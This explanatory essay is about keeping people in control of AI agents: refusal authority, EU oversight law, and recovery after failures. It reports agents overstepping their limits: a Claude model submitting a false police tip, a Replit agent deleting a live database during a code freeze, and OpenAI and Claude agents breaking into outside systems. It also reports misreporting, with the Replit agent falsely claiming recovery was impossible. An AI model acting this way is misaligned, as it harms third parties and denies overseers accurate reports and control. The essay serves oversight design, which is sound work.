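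Next, the engineer predicts the likely fault by assuming that the work has passed every test but is still wrong, and asking where the mistake would be. The six silent defects in the experiment suggest where to look. They involved two easily confused categories, an exact boundary, records arriving out of order, one person appearing in two lists, and words that differ only in capital letters. Several predictions are better than one, because in five cases people tested for a plausible fault that was not the actual one.

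The agent used daytime measurements to choose how much memory each of the shop's programs may use. The engineer remembers that the payment service needs much more memory at three in the morning, when it reconciles the day's payments, and will crash if its limit is too low. An engineer must know how the shop works to predict this, and someone who cannot think of any likely fault should ask a colleague who knows the system better.

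Finally, the engineer needs a test that would fail if the predicted fault were present. The engineer can apply the new settings to a copy of the servers and run the night-time reconciliation on it in the afternoon. If the limit is too low, the copy will crash without affecting customers.

The engineer should write down the expected result before running the test, based on the requirement, not the program's output. People in the experiment sometimes saw evidence of a defect without recognising it, and a written expectation makes the mismatch harder to overlook. After a correction, the engineer should rerun the failed test and the earlier ones, because the correction may be incomplete or may have broken something else.

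The agent can write and run the tests, but the person should decide which risk the tests address and what the right answer is. Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves both decisions to the agent. One participant in the experiment noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the function ignored capitalization, tested this, and found that the code failed.

Nobody has yet tested this procedure as a whole. The people who produced revealing evidence may have been better programmers who would have done well anyway. In the second round, participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31% in the first, although they were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum (about 92% did so in both rounds). Practice may explain part of the improvement.

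The extra time seems manageable for small changes. Five minutes on each of 44 pull requests a month would take a developer less than four hours, though real changes are often larger than a single function and would take longer. A company can save time by using the full procedure only where a hidden fault would be expensive. One developer in the Microsoft interviews let agents work freely on prototypes built only for a demonstration, and a quick look is enough for those.

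## Giving the approver the authority to refuse

Suppose the engineer at the online shop runs the night-time reconciliation on the copied servers, and the payment service crashes. The new settings should go back to the agent. But the release is due at five, the engineer's team has a weekly target for changes released, and the only person who can move the deadline is in a meeting. Company policy clearly allows the engineer to refuse, but the engineer may approve the settings anyway.

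### Formal and usable authority

Formal authority is the right to refuse an action, stop an agent or reverse what it has done. It usually comes from a job description, a company policy or a law. Usable authority is the ability to exercise that right in a real case without facing consequences the person can't bear.

| What a refusal needs | Formal authority only | Usable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The engineer may stop the agent, but only an administrator's account can do it | The engineer's own account can stop the agent at any hour |
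| Time | The engineer may reject any request, but has 60 to answer every hour | The schedule allows ten minutes for each serious request |
| Backing | Managers routinely approve what the engineer has refused | A manager who overrules a refusal must give a reason and answer for the result |
| No penalty for delay | A refusal lowers the engineer's weekly output | Time spent on a refusal counts as finished work |

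An auditor can easily find a broken stop button. It is harder to tell when lack of time or fear of a penalty keeps an engineer from refusing, because the button works when tested and a refusal would take effect if the engineer made one.

The shop's storage volume can illustrate the effect of a penalty. Deleting it had a 0.5% chance of being a $400,000 mistake, so approving the request without the extra check costs the shop an average of $2,000. Suppose that holding the request for an hour costs the shop $200 and that the check would reveal any mistake. The shop should then want the engineer to hold the request.

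The engineer's own costs are different. Suppose missing the weekly target costs them $100 in bonus, and taking the blame for a lost volume would do $5,000 of damage to their career. Approving then costs the engineer an average of $25, and holding the request costs $100. The shop gains from a hold whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.05%, but the engineer gains only when it is above 2%. An engineer who considered only their own costs would approve every request with a risk between those two figures.

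Most engineers also care about the shop and its customers, so the real gap is probably smaller. The shop could remove most of it by not counting the delay against the engineer.

### Reviewers at two health insurers

Two American health insurers have been sued over reviewers who, according to news reports, had the formal power to disagree with a computer system but little practical chance to do so. Neither system is an AI agent, and both companies deny the accusations.

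UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need rehabilitation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation in which the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool projected.

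For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so one extra day would far exceed the goal. If the goal applied to an employee's average, someone with 100 such patients could allow 20 extra days in total, enough to give a fifth of them one more day. An ordinary limit on costs would leave the employee free to decide which patients needed longer. When the goal is measured from the tool's own projection, every disagreement with the tool is a deviation, whether or not the tool is right.

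UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that it is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on the federal Medicare agency's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That could be true even if the reported goal existed, because managers can judge employees by how closely they follow a tool that is officially a guide.

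No court has decided whether the accusations are true. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs also want to represent other patients, and in May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. The two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to change its defence when the *Plaintiffs' Response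 to Motion to Amend* (2026) was filed on 17 August.

At Cigna, the reported problem was time. Its PxDx system checks whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that they could reject a claim without opening the patient's file. Courthouse News, citing the same investigation, reports that one doctor refused as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

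Cigna's doctors may have had full authority to disagree with the system, but nobody can find a reason to disagree in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, 60,000 refusals take 20 hours and 300,000 take 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each of the 300,000 would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". Its statement, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, described PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that uses neither AI nor an algorithm and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. If the check is that simple, a doctor's signature may add little, and the company could say openly that it decides these claims by a fixed rule and keep its doctors for appeals.

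The dispute is partly about whether that would be legal. California law requires medical professionals to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the central question is whether anything other than human review can meet that standard. The judge has since dismissed three plaintiffs, whose claims Cigna says never went through PxDx, and let the rest of the case go forward in part. The case was still pending on 24 August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

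If the reports are accurate, the two companies would need different remedies. A doctor with 60,000 claims to sign would need more time, while an employee whose manager measures deviation from the tool against a target would need that target dropped.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule requiring human review can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green reviewed the research and found that people mostly cannot.

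The rule does harm by making faulty software acceptable. Suppose a city wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest benefit claimants as frauds. The city would have to defend the software's error rate if there were no reviewer, but with one it can answer that an official makes every final decision. If the official catches few of the errors, the review barely protects claimants, but the city is now using the software. The vendor can also blame the official for any error that gets through, and the official can blame the software.

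Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's framework to new state laws. These overseers are often short of time. Green told the Financial Times that they have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), where Green teaches.

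The best reply is that a duty to provide human review gives people something to enforce. The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely partly on company policies that, they argue, promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary (passage quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Their case would have been weaker without such a promise or a state law requiring proper review. Human review can also work, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial.

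This reply succeeds only if somebody checks whether the review is real. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts two ways to check. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and has a stop button. An empirical test measures whether the overseer's involvement improves the outcome. A company could pass the checklist while giving its reviewers 1.2 seconds per case. Green's objection is therefore strong when companies prove their oversight with paperwork, but much weaker when they have tested it.

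### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, summarises the idea.

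One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. They made serious mistakes, but an account that ends there leaves out the airline and the manufacturer, which had put pilots who seldom flew by hand at high altitude in a position where they had to do it without warning.

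An approval log makes this kind of blame easy because it records the engineer's name, the time and the click on "Approve", but may leave out the 60 requests the engineer had answered in the previous hour, the missing backup and the manager who had asked why the last release was late. Elish's evidence shows how operators come to take blame that belongs elsewhere, but it cannot show how often this happens because it comes from a few famous accidents and the media coverage of them.

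A defender of individual responsibility can reply that operators are sometimes at fault, and that people who never answer for their approvals have less reason to read what they approve. In the storage example, raising the engineer's share of the blame from $5,000 to more than $20,000 would make holding the request worthwhile. Aviation also offers a way to make responsibility fair, by pairing it with authority. Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command both directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires.

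The company can hold an approver responsible as long as it also gives them matching authority. But authority is not always enough. The pilots of Flight 447 had all the authority they needed but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. After a failure, the company should find out what the approver could see, how long they had and what consequences they would have faced for refusing before it decides how much to blame them. It could record most of these facts with each approval.

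### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act splits the duty to provide oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include those used for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

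An agent that maintains an ordinary online shop's servers would probably not be high-risk, but one that screens the shop's job applicants normally would be.

Article 14 is mainly about the system's design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (Council of the EU, 2024). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The system must also enable its assigned overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

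| What the overseer must be able to do | What the Article leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | How many systems one person may monitor |
| Stay aware of automation bias | What to do about it, since awareness alone does not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | How much time the person gets |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether a manager may overrule or penalise the decision |
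| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Whether the person needs someone's permission first |

The last two rows concern authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online commentary, interprets the Article as requiring an override that the overseer can use without escalating the matter. That is a sensible reading, because if the overseer needs a manager's consent, the manager makes the final decision. But the Article does not state this requirement explicitly. It specifies how many people must agree only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

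Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes close to covering the skill and authority that approvers need, and "support" could reasonably include enough time and a manager who backs them. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must also suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty falls on the organisation, so the individual overseer still needs someone inside it who will act on a warning.

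Neither Article sets a minimum time per decision, prohibits targets for agreeing with the system or requires a company to measure what share of errors its overseers catch. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but refusing an agent's request is not reporting a breach. A lawyer could argue that someone who loses a bonus for each refusal lacks the "necessary" authority. No court can have ruled on that yet, because the duty does not apply until the end of 2027.

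### The new dates and the weaker literacy duty

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the listed purposes from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted on 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

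| Duty | Original date | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Article 4, on staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |

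If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that buys a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore have no duties to its overseers under Article 26 until the agent's design changes significantly. Agents change often, so it could matter a great deal whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

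The official version on EUR-Lex leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged but replaces Article 4, which covers every AI system, including the shop's server agent. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers said they made the change because of the burden on companies, especially small ones.

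The change does not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems, who will still need the competence and training to do so. Until December 2027, though, the weaker duty is the only one of the three that applies to anyone. An introductory course on AI may well satisfy it without teaching an engineer which storage volumes hold customer records.

### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

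The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

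The Article could cover an agent that rejects job applicants, closes customers' accounts or refuses them credit, but not one that restarts a server. A company might hope to avoid the Article by having an employee confirm each decision, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as human involvement.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies an automatic result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer who signed refusals every 1.2 seconds without opening the files would therefore be unlikely to count as human involvement of this kind. The guidelines are not binding law, but regulators use them.

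The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A loan applicant whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of the method, but not the weight it gave each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

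The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap. The agency could avoid its duties because it did not make the final decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Having a person at the end of the process is therefore not enough to take the earlier automated step outside Article 22. The court did not specify what a lender's employee would have to do for human involvement to count, and the case concerned a score from an outside company, so a business whose own agent recommends rejections cannot be sure how a court would apply the judgment. Its position would be much stronger if its reviewers saw the full file, had time to read it and could change the result without asking anyone. The outcomes alone prove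 little, since reviewers might agree with nearly every recommendation because the recommendations were good.

### A specification for the right to refuse

The law leaves most of the practical details to the company, which should write them down before the agent starts work. The table does this for the online shop, and its contents don't depend on whether the agent is legally high-risk.

| Question | Rule |
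|---|---|
| Who may refuse a request? | The engineer assigned to it |
| Who may stop the agent? | Any engineer on duty, including one who was not assigned to the request |
| By what means? | A control outside the agent that blocks new actions and withdraws its access, available from the engineer's own account |
| Without whose consent? | The manager's, the release team's, the supplier's and the agent's |
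| What if nobody answers? | The action stays blocked, and the request goes to a second engineer |
| Who may overrule a refusal? | A named manager outside the release team, in writing, after reading the engineer's reason |
| Who may restart the agent? | Two people, one of whom did not order the stop |
| What happens to output targets? | Time spent on refusals and stops counts as completed work, and nobody has a target for agreeing with the agent |

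One person can stop the agent but restarting it takes two, because a needless stop costs much less than a harmful run of actions. Suppose a needless stop costs the shop $100 in delayed work, and a stop that prevents a harmful run saves $50,000. The rule then saves money overall if more than one stop in 500 is justified. It would suit a hospital's monitoring system or a power grid less well, since an abrupt halt there could itself be dangerous. The people who design the recovery process must also ensure that a stop leaves the servers in a safe state.

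The control for stopping an agent has to be outside the agent, because a typed instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it. Developers are trying to make their models obey, and in September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a perfectly obedient model would not help an engineer who isn't allowed to give the order. Withdrawing the agent's access works without the model's cooperation, provided the agent has no other credentials.

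The rule lets a manager overrule the engineer because the engineer may be wrong. Managers sometimes know things that an engineer does not, and some delays do more harm than the fault they prevent. A manager who overrules a refusal takes responsibility for the decision. If the manager releases the settings and the payment service fails, the log contains the engineer's refusal and the manager's name and reason. The manager should not belong to the release team, because someone with a deadline to meet has the same incentive as the engineer in the storage example, and often a stronger one.

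The shop has to adjust its output targets for the time refusals take, because a general promise not to punish refusals is hard to rely on. Suppose an engineer is expected to complete 40 ten-minute reviews a day and spends an hour investigating one refusal. The shop should lower that day's target by six reviews, to 34. It also has to adjust the team's release target, or the pressure to approve will come from colleagues instead of the manager.

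An engineer who loses nothing by refusing might refuse too much, and each unnecessary refusal costs the shop $200. If the shop limited refusals, an engineer close to the limit would again start approving doubtful requests. A colleague could instead read a sample of refusals each month and discuss the unnecessary ones with whoever made them, without affecting anyone's pay. The shop can judge the engineer's accuracy separately, using test cases where it already knows the right answer.

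Under these rules, the engineer reviewing the faulty settings sends them back at twenty to five, attaches the crash report and leaves the manager to decide whether to overrule. The team misses the five o'clock release, and its target for the week drops by one.

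## Taking over and repairing the damage

Suppose the engineer at the online shop had approved the faulty settings instead of sending them back. At three in the morning the payment service runs out of memory and crashes. The agent is allowed to repair routine faults alone, so it restarts the service, which crashes again. It then takes memory from other programs and restarts the night-time reconciliation from the beginning, which pays 20 customers' refunds a second time. It also emails the payment software's supplier for help and attaches an error log containing customers' addresses. The engineer, who was asleep, now has to take over as the recovery operator.

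### The seven steps

A recovery can fail at any step because the person lacks skill, information or authority.

| Step | Skill | Information | Authority | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Telling a real failure from a brief dip | An alarm that does not depend on the agent | The right to declare an emergency and wake colleagues | Customers report the fault first |
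| Stop the agent | Knowing what keeps running after a stop | A list of the agent's accounts and jobs | A stop that needs nobody's consent | New actions appear in the log after the stop |
| Find what it changed | Tracing how one change led to another | A log the agent cannot edit, and a copy of the system from before the failure | Access to every system the agent used | The engineer has only the agent's account |
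| Contain the effects | Judging what to shut off | Which customers and systems depend on the damaged part | The right to close part of the shop | Damage spreads while people ask for permission |
| Restore service and data | Rebuilding without the agent | Where the clean copies are and how old they are | Access to the backups | Nobody on duty can open a backup |
| Confirm the repair | Choosing a test that would expose the fault | What normal operation looks like | The right to keep the agent off until the test passes | The same fault returns the next night |
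| Tell those affected | Explaining what happened and what is uncertain | Who they are and how to reach them | Permission to speak before the investigation ends | They find out weeks later |

The steps overlap in practice. The engineer can close the checkout before knowing everything the agent changed, and can warn the payment provider while a backup is still loading. But the engineer has to stop the agent early, because a running agent can undo repairs as fast as the engineer makes them.

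Under the shop's rules, any engineer on duty may order the agent stopped. Withdrawing the agent's access blocks new actions, but a script it has already started on a server may keep running, and a job it scheduled for four o'clock may still run. The engineer has to find and stop those separately.

### How delay multiplies the work

Suppose the agent takes 20 actions a minute. An alarm wakes the engineer 15 minutes after the crash, and the engineer needs another five minutes to log in, see that the agent is making things worse and stop it. By then the agent has taken 20 × 20 = 400 actions. If the engineer spends 30 seconds examining each one, the job takes 200 minutes. An engineer who stops the agent at 3:20 therefore has a complete list of the changes at 6:40.

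Let *n* be the minutes needed to notice the failure, *s* the minutes needed to stop the agent, *r* the agent's actions per minute and *e* the minutes needed to examine one action. Then

time from failure to complete list = (*n* + *s*) × (1 + *re*)

Here *re* is 20 × 0.5 = 10, so every minute of delay costs 11 minutes: the minute itself and ten minutes of examination.

| Improvement | Actions to examine | Time to examine them | Time from failure to complete list |
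|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 3 h 20 min | 3 h 40 min |
| Stop in 1 minute instead of 5 | 320 | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 56 min |
| Notice in 5 minutes instead of 15 | 200 | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Examine each action in 15 seconds instead of 30 | 400 | 1 h 40 min | 2 h |

Cutting a minute from noticing helps as much as cutting a minute from stopping, but noticing takes three times as long, so the shop has more to gain there. It should work on that delay first, unless a faster stop is very easy to build. For example, putting the stop control on the engineer's phone might take a day's work and would save 44 minutes. Faster examination saves nearly as much time as faster noticing, but it doesn't prevent any of the 400 actions.

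The shop could notice problems sooner by setting an alarm on the number of completed payments per minute, which the agent does not report and cannot adjust. An alarm that sounds when the agent restarts the same service three times would probably also have woken the engineer within a few minutes.

The engineer may not need to examine all 400 actions. If 280 of them only read files, skipping those leaves 120, which would take an hour to check. Skipping them is risky because a read can matter later, as it did when the agent emailed the error log to the supplier. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it does not apply to a sudden loss like the one at PocketOS.

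### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Fifteen minutes is quick compared with some real cases. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the tip claimed its sender had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

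Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. It did not stop the testing process until it discovered the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The tip did little harm, because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police also say that a person vets every tip before anyone follows it up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Both can be right, since the police's safeguards limited the harm and Anthropic's monitoring did not. Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, so luck may have helped limit the harm.

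In this case the model was completing its task and nothing crashed, so an alarm triggered by failures would not have gone off. Noticing the problem quickly would have required an alarm for effects on the outside world, such as one that alerts a person whenever an agent submits a form to a real website. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This avoids the problem there, but a shop can't do the same if its agent has to deal with suppliers and customers.

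### Why a sudden takeover is hard

By 3:20 the engineer has stopped the agent but does not yet understand what has gone wrong. The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example of people having to take over before they understood the situation. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), the autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

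A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the speed became valid again and the alarm came back. A crew that already understood the situation might have made sense of this, but these pilots had to work out what was happening from instruments that seemed to contradict each other.

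One accident with several causes cannot show how much the automation contributed. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested its effect more directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. Some had no help, some had partial help, and some had the system decide for them. When the system failed and participants had to continue alone, those who had worked under full automation took longer to make their first decision than those who had decided by hand. The effect was smaller with partial automation.

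The participants who used automation still perceived the basic facts of the situation but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the shift from making decisions to monitoring the system's decisions, more than a lapse in attention. If that applies to the server agent, choosing some of the repairs during the previous week might have prepared the engineer to take over, while accurate readings on a screen would not have.

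Repairing software differs from flying an aircraft in several ways, most of which favour the engineer. A crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think, but an engineer can usually freeze the servers and spend an hour reading. The shop loses sales during that hour, but the damage stops growing. The engineer can also rehearse a repair on a copy of the system and call a colleague who knows it better. For most software, then, the first few minutes should go to stopping the agent and freezing the system, and the repair can wait. The aircraft comparison fits better when nobody can safely pause the system, as with a power grid.

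In other ways the engineer is worse off than the pilots. The autopilot signaled that it had disconnected and then stopped, but a failing agent may keep working in a dozen systems at once without setting off an alarm. Pilots also know in advance which controls an autopilot can move, while an agent with command-line access may have made a kind of change that nobody at the shop has seen before.

### The Replit deletion and the agent's own account

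The quickest way to learn what an agent did is to ask it, but the answer may be wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. The agent said this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what options were available.

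It hardly matters for the recovery which of these was true, because Lemkin could find out whether the data still existed only by trying to restore it. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data that he could still recover. Trying a rollback is a small effort compared with losing the data, so a recovery operator should copy whatever is left and then test any claim that data is gone for good. The operator should likewise test any claim that everything is back to normal.

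Copying the logs before rolling back is just as important. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback feature covers both database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. Someone who rolls back immediately could therefore restore the data but lose part of the record of how the agent came to delete it.

Even with good logs, people can miss incidents if they leave relevant logs out of their search. After several Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access, and that these contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search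 to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (2%) that an initial scan flagged, and found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

The first search failed because Anthropic was wrong about which models could reach the internet. The shop could make the same mistake by searching only the logs of the payment servers, when the agent also had an email account. The engineer should start from a list of every credential the agent held and check what the agent did with each one. As a second check, the engineer can compare the servers with a copy from before three o'clock, which will reveal changes missing from the logs but not emails the agent sent.

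### What the shop can and cannot undo

Once the engineer knows what the agent did, the remaining work depends on whether each action can be reversed, compensated for, or neither.

| Kind of action | Example from the night | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent cut the memory limits of other programs | Load the saved settings from the day before |
| Can be compensated for | The reconciliation paid 20 refunds twice | Ask for the money back, or accept the loss |
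| Neither | The agent sent customers' addresses to a supplier | Ask the supplier to delete them, and tell the customers |

Compensation means taking a new action to make up for an old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem defined this precisely for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long operation into smaller ones and pair each with a compensating operation that cancels its intended effect without necessarily returning the database to its earlier state. If the shop recovers a duplicate refund, the customer's balance is right again, but the statement now shows three payments, and the customer may have spent time worrying about them.

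It also requires judgement about money. If the refunds averaged $40, the duplicates cost the shop $800, and asking 20 customers to return the money could cost more in staff time and goodwill. An engineer who knows this but has no authority to write off $800 has to leave the refunds until morning.

Many actions become harder to undo over time. The shop can correct a wrong price freely until a customer buys at that price, and a bank may be able to cancel a payment until it has gone through. Stopping further damage is therefore urgent, even when repairs can wait. At 3:20 the engineer should pause all outgoing payments and email before starting on the memory limits, because the next batch of refunds may still be waiting to go out.

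Restoring a backup can cause new damage. Suppose the second reconciliation left wrong balances in the order database, and the last backup dates from two o'clock. Loading it would correct the balances but erase every order from the hour before the crash. At one order a minute, 60 customers would have paid for goods that the shop has no record of selling. The engineer could restore only the balances, or load the whole backup and re-enter the 60 orders from the payment provider's records. To choose, the engineer needs to know how the shop's data fits together, which the backup software does not show.

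A payment service may still have errors after it is running again. To confirm the repair, the engineer should run the reconciliation on a copy of the servers with the old settings, and compare the night's total refunds with the payment provider's figure. Because the fault appeared only at three in the morning, somebody should also watch the service at three the next night before the agent gets its access back.

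### The Medicare breach and the late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

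| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

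The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Noticing the incident took the longest, but the 29 days between OpenAI recording it and emailing the agency are harder to excuse. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, also considers the late notice more serious than the hack. During those four weeks, the agency did not know that its portal would carry out commands from strangers, so it had no reason to repair the portal, and someone with worse intentions could have used the same weakness.

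ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The extra time did not produce a reliable account. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement at the end of September, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Waiting was understandable, since a premature warning can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but a short warning in August, with a correction later, would have served the agency better.

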